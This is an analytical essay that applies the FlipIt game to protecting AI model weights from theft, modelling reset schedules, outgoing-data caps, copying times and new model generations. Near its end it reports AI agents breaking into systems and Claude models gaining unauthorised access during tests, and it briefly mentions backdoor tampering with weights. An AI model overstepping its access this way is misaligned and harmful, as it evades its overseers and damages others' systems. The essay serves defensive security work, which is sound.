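A defender can make a stolen password or key useless by replacing it. The defender can't do the same with stolen weights, because they are valuable in themselves and run on the thief's own machines. Police might seize one of those machines, but nobody could be sure that the thief had made no other copies.

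The *theft hazard* $h$ is the rate at which a first complete copy occurs, given that none has occurred yet. If it stays constant, the probability that nobody has copied the weights by time $t$ is

$$e^{-ht}.$$

If the risk of theft is 1% a year, the chance that the weights have never been stolen is about 90% after ten years and 37% after a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero. A developer that repeats the same precautions forever will therefore eventually lose control of the weights, whereas a FlipIt defender can keep the same share of control indefinitely by repeating the same schedule.

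This conclusion depends on the hazard staying constant. If it started at 10% a year and halved every year, the total future hazard would be about 0.14, and the weights would have an 87% chance of never leaking. For that to happen, security would have to keep improving faster than the attackers do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects pressure in the opposite direction, because its computing is spreading across more providers, some with less mature security, and AI is improving faster than defences are.

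### Averages that ignore the theft

FlipIt's long-run averages give a single loss no weight, however large it is. Suppose a theft costs the developer a single amount $L$. By time $t$, it has contributed

$$\frac{L}{t}$$

to the developer's average loss, which tends to zero as $t$ grows. A loss of \$1 billion averages \$100 million a year over a decade and \$1 million a year over a thousand years. Weekly resets at an invented \$50,000 each cost \$2.6 million a year however long the average runs. In the limit only the resets count, so a developer that maximised FlipIt's benefit would never reset.

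It doesn't help to treat the theft as a continuing loss. Say that the stolen copy costs the developer $c$ a year from the time of the theft, $T$, onwards. The average loss up to a later time $t$ is then

$$c\,\frac{t-T}{t},$$

which tends to $c$ whatever $T$ is. With a constant hazard, theft is certain to happen eventually. Every schedule therefore leads to the same average loss from theft, and the best schedule is again the one that spends nothing on resets. A developer that kept its weights safe for fifty years would get no credit for it.

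The score has to depend on when the theft happens. Discounting would do this, but a simpler way is to use the probability that nobody will have a copy by a chosen date. That probability may be very different from the control share, as the example below with two footholds a year shows.

### What a reset reveals

In the version of FlipIt with a button and a light, a player who presses the button learns who was in control. A reset at an AI developer might similarly reveal a foothold, for instance if engineers find a malicious program on a server they are about to rebuild. They still won't know whether the intruder copied the weights, since reading a file doesn't change it. Logs of outgoing traffic may help, but an intruder with enough access can alter the logs or disguise the copy as ordinary traffic. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years, and by then the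 logs may no longer exist.

Password owners often don't know about a theft either. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that a defender who resets a password doesn't learn whether someone had stolen it. This does no lasting harm, because the new password locks out any thief. With weights, the developer should act differently if there has been a theft. If it knew of one, it could warn governments and the people whom the stolen model might harm.

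The developer can at least estimate the probability. In an invented example, 30% of intruders who reach a particular server copy the weights, and the developer's monitoring would detect 80% of such copying. Engineers find a foothold there, and the monitoring has raised no alarm. The probability that the intruder made a copy is

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.2}{0.3\times 0.2+0.7}\approx 8\%.$$

Better monitoring reduces this probability, but another reset does not. If monitoring detected 98% of copying, the probability would be below 1%. This is a good reason to look for copying directly, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* does, rather than only for intruders.

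With model weights, it is also harder to tell why an attacker has stopped. In FlipIt, an attacker who has stopped moving for good has given up. A thief who has the weights has no reason to return for the same model, so after a successful theft the developer may see fewer attacks and conclude that its security is working.

### Why faster resets do not deter

Frequent resets deter attackers in FlipIt because they shorten the time an attacker is rewarded for each takeover. If the attacker doesn't know the schedule, regular resets less than $2k_1$ apart are enough to deter it.

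Now suppose that copying is instant and that a copy is worth $V$ to the attacker, measured in the same units as the attack cost $k_1$. The profit on the first attack is

$$V-k_1.$$

As with the finished archive of documents, the attack is worthwhile whenever $V>k_1$, regardless of the resecuring interval. Announcing the schedule in advance greatly helped the defender in FlipIt, but it makes no difference here. If an attempt succeeds only with probability $q$, the attack is worthwhile when $qV>k_1$.

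GPT-4 reportedly cost \$78 million to train, which can serve as a rough value for a copy to a competitor. RAND gives \$500,000 as an example price for a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. At that price per attempt, an attacker who failed 99 times out of 100 would spend \$50 million per success, still less than the copy is worth. This is only an illustration, since a real theft would need more than a single browser flaw, and the value of a copy depends on who has it.

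One more attack may cost a state much less than such prices suggest. RAND explains that governments develop and maintain hacking tools they can use many times, so they spend most of the money before choosing a particular target. When a state then targets an AI developer, $k_1$ is only the additional cost of that operation.

Meanwhile, $V$ may be rising. Anthropic argues that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make stealing the weights more attractive, because a model's abilities become harder to get in other ways. Developers have good reasons for those measures, but the measures increase the need for weight security.

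A developer can still deter theft by making break-ins more expensive or less likely to succeed. Resets help with this only if they stop an attacker before the copy is complete, which is impossible when copying is instant.

### Two footholds a year

An invented example shows how the control share compares with the risk of theft. Suppose intruders break in at random times, at an average rate of $\nu=2$ a year, and can copy the weights immediately. The developer resets its systems every $\delta$ years, and each reset removes any intruder.

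In the usual FlipIt calculation, we ask how much of the time the developer's systems are free of intruders. At time $s$ after a reset, the probability that nobody has broken in since is $e^{-\nu s}$. The developer's control share is the average of this over the interval,

$$\gamma_0=\frac{1}{\delta}\int_0^\delta e^{-\nu s}\,ds=\frac{1-e^{-\nu\delta}}{\nu\delta}.$$

The weights remain uncopied only if the attacker has never gained a foothold. The probability of this over one year is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, regardless of $\delta$.

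| Time between resets | Developer's control share | Time with an intruder inside, per year | Chance of no copy after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 79% | 78 days | 14% |
| One month | 92% | 29 days | 14% |
| One week | 98% | 7 days | 14% |
| One day | 99.7% | 1 day | 14% |
| One hour | 99.99% | 1 hour | 14% |

Moving from monthly to weekly resets is a clear improvement by FlipIt's measure, because it removes about three quarters of the time that intruders spend inside. But the developer's chance of getting through the year without a theft of the weights stays at 14%, the same as if it never reset. Half of all developers in this position would lose their weights within about four months.

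Preventing footholds does help. If the developer halved the rate of footholds to one a year, the chance that no copy had been made after a year would rise to 37%. To reach 90%, the developer would have to cut the rate to about one every nine and a half years.

The example slightly understates the value of resets because it assumes they don't affect how often an intruder reaches the weights. Someone who buys a stolen login and waits a week to use it will fail if the developer has changed it in the meantime. Van Dijk and colleagues also suggest modelling an advanced persistent threat as a series of stages, each with its own FlipIt game. An intruder may start on an engineer's laptop and need several more steps to reach the weights, and a reset at any of those steps could stop the theft. In both cases, resets help the developer by lowering the rate at which intruders reach the weights, which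 the control share doesn't measure.

### Losses that a reset can end

FlipIt is much better suited to some of an AI developer's other assets than to finished weights. Computing power is probably the best fit. An intruder who runs their own programs on the developer's chips prevents the developer from using them, gains more the longer this goes on, and loses all access at the next thorough reset.

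Suppose (with invented figures) that control of a group of servers is worth \$20,000 a day to either side, a break-in costs \$60,000 and a full reset costs \$10,000. A break-in then costs as much as three days of control is worth. By the basic game's drop-out threshold, resets less than six days apart deter an attacker who doesn't know when they happen. Resetting just often enough to do this costs the developer about \$1,700 a day, far less than the \$20,000 a day that control is worth.

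If reusable tools of the kind RAND describes let the attacker break in again for \$6,000, resets would have to come less than about 14 hours apart, at a cost of nearly \$17,000 a day, and deterrence would hardly be worth it. The resets must also be thorough. In a variant that van Dijk and colleagues describe but do not solve, each player has a cheap move and an expensive one. Patching a machine removes an intruder who used a published flaw, but removing one who used a flaw nobody else knew about takes a full reinstallation.

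A developer can also take back access to a model that runs on its own servers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model over the internet. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

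A scheduled key change would have stopped the contractors from using that key, but they could have used the same flaw to get another. Ending access also doesn't take back answers someone has already collected for distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they clearly improve the new model at risky tasks. An early reset can therefore prevent much of the damage.

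*Tampering* means changing the weights, for example so that the model behaves badly when it sees a secret phrase. RAND leaves this threat out of its report, though it recognises the importance of protecting a model's integrity. FlipIt's idea of control makes sense again here, because customers are using either the developer's version of the model or the attacker's. The developer can restore the original from a trusted copy. It can also check for changes by comparing a short digital fingerprint of the file with that of the trusted copy, so a reset can reveal tampering but not theft. This works only if the trusted copy is clean. If the attacker interfered with training, the developer may restore the same hidden behaviour every time. A reset also can't undo harm the altered model has already done to users.

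Unfinished research is a less obvious case. An intruder with access to the developer's internal messages and code learns about new ideas as they appear. A reset can't undo what the intruder has already read, but it cuts off access to later work, which is still worth protecting.

Companies keep their old documents, so an intruder who gets back in after three months can read everything written while they were locked out. The resets may only have delayed them. To do more than delay an intruder, the developer could encrypt each period's documents with a new key and keep the old keys off the network. Van Dijk and colleagues mention several cryptographic schemes of this kind. *Forward-secure* schemes protect the keys of earlier periods after a theft. Others protect later keys too, but they involve a second party whenever the key changes.

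If intruders again gain two footholds a year and the developer changes the document key at every system reset, each intruder can read all the documents from the current period but none from earlier or later ones. Intruders then see on average a little under two months' worth of documents a year with monthly resets, and about two weeks' worth with weekly resets.

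## What resecuring can still do: interrupting a copy in progress

Resets would not protect the weights if copying were instant, but sending them over a network takes time. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and 93 days at 1 megabit a second. If the developer ends the intruder's foothold before the transfer finishes, the intruder has only part of the model.

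The *copying time* $\tau$ is how many days an intruder must keep a foothold to copy out all the weights. It includes the time spent finding the weights, but over a slow connection nearly all of it is transfer time. If resets come more often than once every $\tau$ days, no intruder has time to finish, provided each reset ends the foothold and forces the intruder to start from scratch.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, by Brown, Rivera and colleagues, shows that compressing the weights before sending them could cut an attacker's transfer time from months to days.

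### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can lengthen $\tau$ by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that do this. They were among more than 100 security controls Anthropic had when it put its ASL-3 security standard into effect in May 2025, and the company singled them out as particularly suited to protecting weights. Unusually heavy traffic can reveal a theft in progress, which security systems can then block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights before detection became very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network.

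Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists these limits first among ten notable controls and describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". It lists no speed for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate $\tau$ for Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the public version of the August report redacts its caveats on six of the ten controls.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes further and calls for hardware that physically caps the outgoing data rate, so that the cap holds even if nobody notices the theft and the intruder controls all the software. The developer would set the cap according to the size of the model. Data too large to send under the cap, such as weights being moved to another data centre, would travel on encrypted drives. According to the draft, this could make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites. Senior security staff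 at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but that doesn't commit either company to the cap.

A cap can't go below what customers need. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text a day, or about 3 terabytes in total. Their assumed model has 1.8 trillion weights and fills 3.6 terabytes. A cap that lets all the answers through would therefore let through as much data as the whole model contains in about 29 hours.

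Customers would notice if an intruder replaced every answer with stolen data. Brown and colleagues assume that the intruder controls at most 200,000 accounts and can hide stolen data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. On these assumptions, an uncompressed copy would take about 16 years if the service sends only text. If each user also gets one image a day, the time falls to about four months. Adding half an hour of speech brings it down to six days, and half an hour of video to less than four hours. Brown and colleagues suggest generating images and sound on separate servers and limiting the traffic between those servers and the ones that hold the language model.

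Compression can also help the defender, because text compresses much better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can have stolen at most 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A developer that compresses its answers before they leave can set a lower cap on outgoing data without slowing service to its customers. The paper suggests having the most capable model send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text for the customer.

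Checking a model's answers also slows a thief. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proves, under some assumptions about trust and cryptography, that an intruder who hides data in the answers must either get caught or send the data out below a known rate. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported a working prototype that checks whether answers leaving the company's live service come from a particular set of weights. The company also planned to run models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

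None of this slows down an employee who can plug a drive into the right machine. Brown and colleagues exclude such insiders from their analysis, and the rest of the argument about copying times applies only to theft over a network.

### The theft hazard when copying takes time

Suppose that intruders gain footholds at random, at an average rate of $\nu$ a year, and that the developer resets all its systems at regular intervals of $\delta$. An intruder gets a complete copy only if the foothold begins at least $\tau$ before the next reset. A foothold is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so a fraction $(\delta-\tau)/\delta$ of them succeed. The theft hazard is therefore

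$$h=\nu\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\delta}\right)\ \text{ if } \delta>\tau, \qquad h=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

No published work on FlipIt seems to contain this formula or the results derived from it below, and the figures in the examples are invented. With two footholds a year and a copying time of 10 days, the formula gives:

| Time between resets | Resets per year | Theft hazard per year | Chance of no copy after one year |
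|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 0 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 90 days | 4 | 1.78 | 17% |
| 30 days | 12 | 1.33 | 26% |
| 12 days | 30 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Just under 10 days | 37 | 0 | 100% |

The first twelve resets a year raise the chance of getting through the year by only 12 percentage points, while the last seven raise it by 28. A company that rebuilds its servers monthly because that seems diligent therefore gains very little here, though it would have done well by FlipIt's measure.

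Overestimating the copying time $\tau$ is also riskier than underestimating it. If a developer believes copying takes 10 days and resets every 9.5 days, but copying takes only 8, it has a 73% chance of getting through the year without a copy being completed. Resetting every 5 days would have protected it in either case, but would have required about twice as many resets.

Regular intervals are again better than random ones. If resets come at exponentially distributed intervals averaging nine days, a third of footholds last the ten days they need, whereas none do if resets come exactly every nine days. Any interval longer than $\tau$ gives intruders an opening, and shorter intervals at other times don't make up for it.

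An attacker who knows the schedule can do better than break in at a random moment. By getting in immediately after a reset, they have the whole interval $\delta$ to copy the weights, and they succeed whenever $\delta$ is longer than the copying time $\tau$. Stopping them requires $\delta<\tau$, the same threshold as before, so a developer that already resets this often is no worse off if the schedule leaks. Random timing is not much of an alternative to frequent resets. With resets every 30 days on average, an attacker who starts just after one would still finish 72% of the time.

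FlipIt also has a threshold for this kind of attacker, $\delta<k_1$, but $k_1$ is a cost, so an attacker who values the resource enough can ignore almost any schedule. The threshold $\tau$ is a physical time. Even an attacker with unlimited money needs 93 days to remove a terabyte from a system that sends out 1 megabit a second, unless the money can buy another route for the data.

Deterrence adds almost nothing to the protection that interruption provides. If copying takes 10 days, resetting every 10 days already stops every attempt. If a copy is worth 100 times as much as a foothold costs, attacking is profitable unless fewer than one foothold in a hundred leads to a copy, which requires resets less than about 10.1 days apart.

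Anthropic's rule that privileged cloud users must log in again every hour is a small working example of periodic resecuring. An intruder who had only a stolen login session would have to send more than 2.2 gigabits a second to remove a terabyte before the session expired. An intruder who controls the employee's laptop could wait for the employee to log in again, because the rule ends the session without removing the intruder from the laptop.

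### How often to reset when a loss is permanent

FlipIt's long-run averages ignore a single loss, so the calculation of the best interval needs discounting. Let $L$ be the loss from a theft in dollars, $\rho$ the yearly discount rate and $k_0$ the cost of a reset, also in dollars this time. If the hazard is constant, the expected discounted loss is

$$L\int_0^\infty h\,e^{-ht}e^{-\rho t}\,dt=\frac{Lh}{h+\rho}.$$

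The developer may never learn of a theft, so assume that it goes on resetting forever. The resets then have a discounted cost of $k_0/(\rho\delta)$, and the total is

$$C=\frac{Lh}{h+\rho}+\frac{k_0}{\rho\delta}.$$

As the number of resets per year rises from zero to $1/\tau$, the hazard falls linearly from $\nu$ to zero. The discounted loss falls increasingly fast, while the cost of the resets rises linearly. The sum of the two is therefore concave and has its minimum at one end of the range, so the developer should either never reset or reset at intervals just shorter than $\tau$. Resetting more often than that only adds to the cost, because the hazard is already zero.

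With a loss of \$10 billion, a discount rate of 10% and resets that cost \$1 million each, the totals are as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Time between resets | Discounted loss from theft | Discounted cost of resets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resets | 9.52 | 0 | 9.52 |
| 90 days | 9.47 | 0.04 | 9.51 |
| 30 days | 9.30 | 0.12 | 9.42 |
| 12 days | 7.69 | 0.30 | 8.00 |
| Just under 10 days | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

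At what price would resets stop being worthwhile? Without them the developer loses \$9.52 billion in discounted terms, which at 10% is equivalent to paying about \$950 million a year forever. Resets every 10 days come 36.5 times a year, so they pay if each costs less than about \$26 million. In symbols, the condition is

$$k_0<\rho\tau L\,\frac{\nu}{\nu+\rho}.$$

When footholds are frequent, the last fraction is close to 1 and the limit is roughly the interest on the loss over one copying time. Doubling the foothold rate then barely changes the limit, because a developer that expects a theft within months already faces nearly the whole loss.

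The all-or-nothing answer depends on $\tau$ being the same for every intruder. Some may find a faster way out or know in advance where the weights are. Suppose instead that the copying time varies at random from one foothold to the next, with an exponential distribution and an average of $1/\mu$. An intruder who has $u$ left until the next reset succeeds with probability $1-e^{-\mu u}$. Averaging over the interval gives

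$$h=\nu\left(1-\frac{1-e^{-\mu\delta}}{\mu\delta}\right)\approx\frac{\nu\mu\delta}{2},$$

where the approximation holds if the interval is much shorter than the average copying time. No schedule brings this hazard to zero, because a few intruders will always be quick enough. But each extra reset now does some good, and a best interval in the middle returns.

If $h$ is far below the discount rate, the discounted loss is about $Lh/\rho$, and the total cost is roughly

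$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{L\nu\mu\delta}{2}+\frac{k_0}{\delta}\right), \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad \delta\approx\sqrt{\frac{2k_0}{\nu\mu L}}.$$

This is FlipIt's square-root rule with $\nu\mu L$ in place of the attack rate. The discount rate cancels because it multiplies both kinds of cost equally.

This example uses the same \$10 billion loss and two footholds a year, with a copying time that averages 10 days. If a reset costs \$10,000, perhaps because software does nearly all the work, the developer should reset about every 1.5 hours. The remaining theft hazard is 0.6% a year. The cost of resets and the expected loss from theft are each about \$60 million a year.

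Resets help in this example because an intruder who loses a foothold needs six months on average to gain another. If the intruder could return immediately, resets would achieve nothing, because interrupting a copy destroys no progress when the copying time is exponentially distributed.

The exponential distribution also overstates the risk of very fast thefts. It implies that some intruders copy everything out within minutes, which a physical cap on outgoing data would prevent. If the cap guaranteed that every copy took at least a day, resetting slightly more often than once a day would bring the hazard to zero for about \$3.7 million a year. In the example, resets and thefts together cost \$120 million a year. A developer therefore gains far more from a guaranteed minimum copying time than from a long average one, which is a good argument for putting the cap in hardware.

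### Resets that miss the intruder

The calculations so far assume that every reset removes every intruder. Suppose that a reset removes a foothold only with probability $q$, independently each time. An intruder who needs $\tau$ to copy the weights has to survive about $\tau/\delta$ resets, so the chance that a foothold leads to a copy is

$$(1-q)^{\tau/\delta}.$$

Resetting just faster than $\tau$ is no longer enough, because an intruder has to survive only one reset. But the chance of success shrinks quickly as the resets become more frequent. The table gives the chance of no copy after one year, again with two footholds a year and a copying time of 10 days:

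| Time between resets | Resets to survive | Each reset removes 90% of footholds | Each reset removes 50% of footholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 5 days | 2 | 98% | 61% |
| 2 days | 5 | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 1 day | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Even a reset that works half the time gives good protection if the developer repeats it every day, but this depends heavily on the failures being independent. Suppose 5% of footholds are ones that no reset can remove, such as a malicious change deep in a machine's hardware or a hidden flaw in the "clean" copy itself. Those footholds alone give a theft hazard of 0.1 a year, so the chance of getting through a year without a theft stays at or below 90%, however often the developer resets. Regular password changes had the same problem when people just added 1 to the old password each time, because an attacker who knew the old password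 could guess the new one.

Intruders are getting better at keeping access to the systems they break into. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group with suspected links to the Russian state that used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malicious programs. When a program had been detected, the agents rewrote and retested it until nothing detected it. The group also stopped security updates on infected machines and automatically registered its own devices in victims' accounts.

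A scheduled rebuild wipes the machine whether or not anyone has detected an intrusion, so it removes even a program rewritten to avoid detection. This is an advantage of periodic resecuring over a defence that acts only after an alarm. But if an intruder has added a device to the company's list of trusted devices, that device can keep its access after the server is rebuilt and the password is changed. A reset therefore has to cover that list too, along with any login sessions and keys the intruder could have created.

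If the developer rebuilds its servers one at a time, an intruder on two of them can use the second to get back into the first. The developer should therefore reset them together, as the defender should in FlipThem when the attacker needs only one resource. If it can't, it should at least cut each rebuilt server off from those not yet rebuilt.

### Pieces that add up

The other weak assumption is that an interrupted intruder has to start again. An intruder who got a third of the model's weights out before a reset still has that third and may come back for the rest.

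If the pieces fit together, the attacker needs a total of $\tau$ inside the developer's systems, and it doesn't matter how many footholds that takes. With $\gamma_1$ as the attacker's control share, the fraction of time that an intruder is inside, the theft takes about

$$\frac{\tau}{\gamma_1}.$$

So FlipIt's measure matters again. With regular resets and rare footholds, $\gamma_1$ is about $\nu\delta/2$. For two footholds a year, all by the same attacker, and a copying time of 10 days, the results are:

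| Time between resets | Time with an intruder inside, per year | Time until the copy is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 9 days | 9 days | 1.1 years |
| 1 day | 1 day | 10 years |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 40 years |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 240 years |

Resetting every nine days would keep the weights safe indefinitely if the thief had to start over after each reset, but would delay the theft by about thirteen months if the thief could keep the parts already copied. If each reset costs \$10,000, and the loss and discount rate are still \$10 billion and 10%, the developer minimizes the total discounted cost by resetting roughly every four hours, which delays the theft by more than 50 years.

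An attacker may also collect the pieces on a forgotten storage server inside the company and send them out later. Anthropic's February report lists a control against this, which stops anyone from writing weights to storage outside the protected area. Resets should also wipe temporary storage.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* recommends tracking how much data has left, in addition to capping how fast it leaves. That count should carry over from one reset to the next. If the developer starts from zero each time, each of ten small thefts looks harmless. A running total for each customer or destination, kept on a machine that the intruder can't reach, could reveal a slow theft that wouldn't be visible in any single interval.

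The developer might instead be able to make the stolen pieces useless, as proactive secret sharing does for keys. Brown and colleagues tested a similar idea for weights, which they credit to Shlegeris (2023). Parts of a language model depend only on the product of two large tables of numbers. The developer can change both tables in ways that cancel out, so the weights change but the model gives exactly the same answers. If the developer does this at regular intervals, a piece stolen in one interval doesn't match a piece stolen in the next.

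But the product stays the same, and Brown and colleagues show that an attacker can use it to bring fragments from different intervals into a common form. They took one layer of a small model, put it into an even smaller one and got it working again after tens of steps of further training. Recovering a whole model at once seemed much harder. The idea may therefore slow a thief down, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to make the pieces worthless. Unlike a renewed share of a secret, which reveals nothing on its own, a disguised piece of a model still contains what the model learned in training.

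*Forensic watermarks*, tiny changes to the weights that record where and when a particular server was running them, were more successful. Computing one took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and the mark survived further training, though it wasn't tested against someone trying to remove it. A developer that wrote a new mark at each reset could tell from a stolen model which interval it came from. This would help the developer decide which foothold to investigate, though it wouldn't prevent the theft.

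### Fewer footholds or slower copying

The developer can reduce the theft hazard by resetting more often, by lowering $\nu$ (making break-ins rarer) or by raising $\tau$ (making copying slower). With resets every 30 days, two footholds a year and a copying time of 10 days, the hazard formula gives a 26% chance of no copy after a year. Halving the foothold rate, halving the interval or doubling the copying time would each raise that chance to 51%. Halving the foothold rate again would raise it to 72%, but repeating either of the other changes would raise it to 100%, because copying would then take longer than the interval between resets.

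Only the ratio $\tau/\delta$ matters, so slower copying can replace frequent resets. If a lower cap raises the copying time from 10 days to 100, the developer needs only about four resets a year instead of 37. Each reset can then be much more thorough, with new hardware and a careful inspection of what is removed, which should also raise $q$.

Slower copying also gives the developer more time to notice the intruder. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, the developer would catch an intruder who needs 10 days about 1% of the time, one who needs 100 days about 10%, and one who needs 1,000 days about 63%. Detection acts like a reset at a random time, except that it happens only when there is an intruder to remove. At 0.1% a day, it takes about three years of intrusion on average, so monitoring this weak can't replace scheduled resecuring.

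Making break-ins rarer protects against damage that an intruder can do immediately, such as reading research notes or tampering with a model, and it still helps if the cap fails. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* looks at 70 past breaches and concludes that three measures could have prevented or seriously hampered more than 65% of them: hardware login keys, a rule that only approved programs may run, and a block on all outgoing connections except those on a list. The block on connections makes copying harder, and the other two mostly make footholds rarer.

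Suppose, generously, that these measures stopped 65% of break-ins at an AI developer outright, cutting the foothold rate from 2 a year to 0.7. If copying were instant, the chance of getting through a year without a theft would rise from 14% to only 50%. A developer would still want all three measures, but lowering the foothold rate alone never brings the hazard to zero.

Some of the three methods are more burdensome than others. A tight cap makes everyday work harder for researchers who are used to moving models around, and each exception they get also shortens $\tau$ for an intruder. Frequent resets interrupt long training runs. Servers that only handle customer requests are easier to reset, because the developer can rebuild a few at a time from a trusted copy while the rest keep running, as long as the rebuilt ones stay separate from those that may still contain an intruder.

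### AI-run intrusions and the foothold rate

AI may be making footholds more frequent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, but that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, leaving less room for error at organisations that neglect basic precautions.

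The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the first five AI-agent attacks that Switzerland has confirmed. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) finds that businesses are also reporting more incidents as AI advances. Some security firms have so much work that they are turning away victims, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, also describes the shortage but notes that not everyone agrees.

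Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied attackers who used Anthropic's models. Their sample was 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and that had enough detail to analyse. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network, which a thief looking for weights would have to do.

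Anthropic's September report includes cases that went further. In one, attackers began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, attackers used one stolen developer token to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Criminals took more than a terabyte from one technology company, so thefts on the scale of a model's weights already happen where nothing limits outgoing data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical.

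Better tools may also make break-ins cheaper. CyberScoop highlights a case from that report in which two Chinese undergraduates' automated system produced more than a dozen potential *zero-days*, flaws still unknown to the software's maker, in one month. RAND's example price for one such flaw in a browser was \$500,000. Even if only a few of the dozen worked, a supply like that would let many more attackers use methods once reserved for states.

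Some intruders may not have a human directing them. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* recounts how an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, stealing logins and moving between machines. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the break-in to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests, after a misconfiguration let them onto the internet.

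This evidence suggests that $\nu$ is rising for organisations in general, but it doesn't measure footholds at AI developers, which have stronger defences than most victims and attract more capable attackers. Many reported incidents would also never lead an attacker to a model's weights. A developer would have to estimate its own rate from the intruders it finds and allow for those it misses.

How much a higher foothold rate matters depends on how long copying takes. If resets are reliable and come too often for any intruder to finish copying, and pieces stolen in separate intrusions can't be combined, the theft hazard is zero at every foothold rate. If copying times vary as in the \$10,000 example, a fourfold rise in the foothold rate would call for resets about every 45 minutes instead of every hour and a half, and the hazard would still double to 1.2% a year.

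AI can also shorten the copying time by finding the weights in hours when a human intruder might have needed weeks, but it can't send data through a hardware cap any faster. Developers should therefore expect to lose most of the delay from an intruder's search, and should base their reset intervals on the transfer time alone.

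## When a stolen copy loses value: new model generations as the defender's move

The hazard formula treats the first complete copy as the end of the game, which is right for a thief who wants one particular model. But a rival company, or a state trying to keep pace with one, probably wants whatever model is best at the time. If such a thief copies a model in June and the developer releases a better one in September, the thief still has the June copy but has to break in again to keep up.

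New model generations provide the best argument for applying FlipIt to weights. Suppose the attacker has control while holding a copy of the developer's current best model. The attacker then gains control by stealing that model, and the developer regains it by producing a better one. Each model can still enter the absorbing state of being stolen, but every new generation gives the developer a file that nobody has stolen yet. Nobody seems to have published this version of the game. The foothold rates and values of control in the examples are invented.

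### A new file to steal every six months

Let $G$ be the time between models, in years. Intruders gain footholds at random at rate $\nu$ and copy the current model instantly. Assume for now that each foothold ends before the next model appears. At time $s$ after a release, the probability that nobody has copied the new model is $e^{-\nu s}$. Averaging over a generation gives the attacker's control share,

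$$\gamma_1=1-\frac{1-e^{-\nu G}}{\nu G}.$$

If the attacker gains two footholds a year and a new model arrives every six months, $\nu G=1$ and the attacker holds the current best model about 37% of the time. The control share is the right measure for a thief like this, with each new model counting as a reset.

This move costs as much as training a model, which for Gemini Ultra was nearly \$200 million by RAND's figures. Suppose the developer loses $c$ a year while a thief holds its best model, and chooses $G$ to minimise that loss plus the cost $k_0$ of each model. The best interval satisfies

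$$1-(1+\nu G)e^{-\nu G}=\frac{\nu k_0}{c},$$

which is the equation that Laszka and colleagues' game gives for resets against slow attacks. At \$200 million a model and two footholds a year, training a new one every six months makes sense as a security measure only if the thief's copy costs the developer about \$1.5 billion a year. Below \$400 million a year, it never makes sense.

Developers train new models to compete, not to devalue stolen copies, so the equation doesn't predict how often they will release one. New releases still make a stolen copy less valuable. Developers get this defence as a by-product of their business, on a schedule their security staff don't set.

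The security staff can choose when to reset, though. An intruder who is still inside when the new weights arrive can copy them immediately. If resets come every $\delta$ years on dates unrelated to the releases, the attacker's share rises to

$$\gamma_1=1-\frac{1-e^{-\nu\delta}}{\nu\delta}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\nu G}}{\nu G},$$

where the first fraction is the chance that nobody is inside when a new model arrives. With two footholds a year, six months between models and resets that remove every intruder, the results are:

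| Resets | Resets per year | Time the attacker holds the best model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% after the first foothold |
| Every three months | 4 | 50% |
| Every month | 12 | 42% |
| Every week | 52 | 38% |
| Just before each new model | 2 | 37% |

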